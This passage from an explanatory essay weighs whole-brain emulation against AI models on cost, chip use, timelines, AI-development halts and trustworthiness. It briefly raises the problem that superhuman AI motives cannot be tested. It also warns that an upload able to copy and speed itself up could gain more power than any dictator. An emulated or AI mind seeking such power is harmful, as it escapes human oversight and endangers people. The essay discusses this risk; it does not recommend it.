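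If AI comes first, it might build the emulations. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work much, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them. The forum memo's author is more hopeful. He thinks that with superhuman AI and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation could follow in a year or so, or in about six months if everything worked the first time. It couldn't be much quicker, because laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing the tissue takes weeks, and the team would want to emulate a mouse before a person. Schons and the memo's author differ mainly over what kind of AI would be helping.

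### Eight thousand dollars or a few cents

By the previous section's figures, an hour of an emulated physicist's thought costs between $8,000 and $40,000, so a 2,000-word briefing that would take her three hours would cost $24,000 to $120,000. A leading language model would use about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to write the briefing, which would cost three to nine cents at the memo's price of $10 to $30 per million tokens.

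The comparison is unfair to the emulation, because a careful AI writes far more than it delivers. But even ten million tokens of notes and discarded drafts would cost $100 to $300. The briefing might be worse than hers, but the customer could commission dozens and hire a human physicist to choose the best.

It is fairer to compare emulations and AI models by the number of chips they use. By the memo's estimate, one running copy of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100 chips, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If future models need 100 chips per copy, the same chips could still run 200 copies.

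Emulations could become much cheaper. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and eight chips are enough to match the brain's performance, an hour of thought at human speed would cost $16. An emulated physicist would then be cheaper than a living one and would need about as much hardware as one of today's AI models. But an AI developer could use the discoveries that made this possible without copying anyone's brain.

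Engineers might instead train an ordinary network to imitate the emulation, as they already train small language models to imitate large ones. The memo's author thinks such a network could predict the next few seconds of the emulated person's behaviour. To capture how her beliefs change over time, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years of her life and train the network on the record. At $8,000 an hour, each of those years would cost about $70 million.

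### What is left for emulation

The case for emulation is strongest if other AI development stops. It might stop because the training methods stop working, in which case Hanson's 1994 argument applies again. Or governments might forbid it as too dangerous and allow emulation as a safer route. The reader of the September 2026 essay who wasn't worried about an emulated mouse gave a good reason for preferring emulation in that case. Ordinary researchers can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, and then do the same with a monkey, but nobody knows how to test whether a superhuman AI has motives that people can live with.

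OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 covered only its own models. To let emulation arrive first, a worldwide halt might have to last for decades if it began before AI could do much of the neuroscience. It would also need rules on partial emulations, because a network trained on recordings from a human cortex is both a step towards emulation and a new kind of AI. Inspectors would have to decide which projects to allow.

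The memo's author calculated how much it would help to spend money on emulation in advance. He assumed that AI had already become advanced enough for a team to build emulations in T = 12 months, and that the halt had the same chance h of collapsing each month. Advance work that saves Δ months makes a difference only if the halt survives until the faster project finishes and collapses before the slower one would have. The chance of this is roughly

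hΔe^(−hT),

which is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). He guessed that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, which gives a chance of at most 0.9%. He then put the chance that the world agrees to a halt, and that emulations are useful during it, at about 1%. The formula is sound, but both inputs are guesses. Someone who thought that $100 million would save a year of work would get a very different answer.

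People might also have more reason to trust an emulated mind than other kinds of AI. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* includes a suggestion to copy AI safety researchers and run the copies faster, because a mind that began as a human one may come with a better guarantee than a language model does. That guarantee holds only if the copy is accurate, and it weakens each time engineers use machine learning to fill a gap in their knowledge. Humans have also behaved badly when given great power over others, and an upload that could speed itself up and multiply would have more power than any dictator. Schons began studying emulation because he hoped it would give AI human values. He is now less certain, given how quickly AI is developing, and sees emulations mainly as tools for studying the brain.

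An emulation could still offer information that exists only in one person's head, which no other AI can. Suppose a mathematician dies halfway through a ten-year research programme, leaving a few cryptic pages. A model trained on her papers can't recover her plan, but a faithful emulation would remember it. But if another AI could prove the same theorems by its own methods, her plan would have little mathematical value.

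A copied person's judgment is harder for other AI to replace when people want it because it is hers. If she founded an institution and its members want to know what she would have decided about something she never discussed, a better answer from a more intelligent AI won't satisfy them. One accurate copy of her running at human speed would be enough to answer them.
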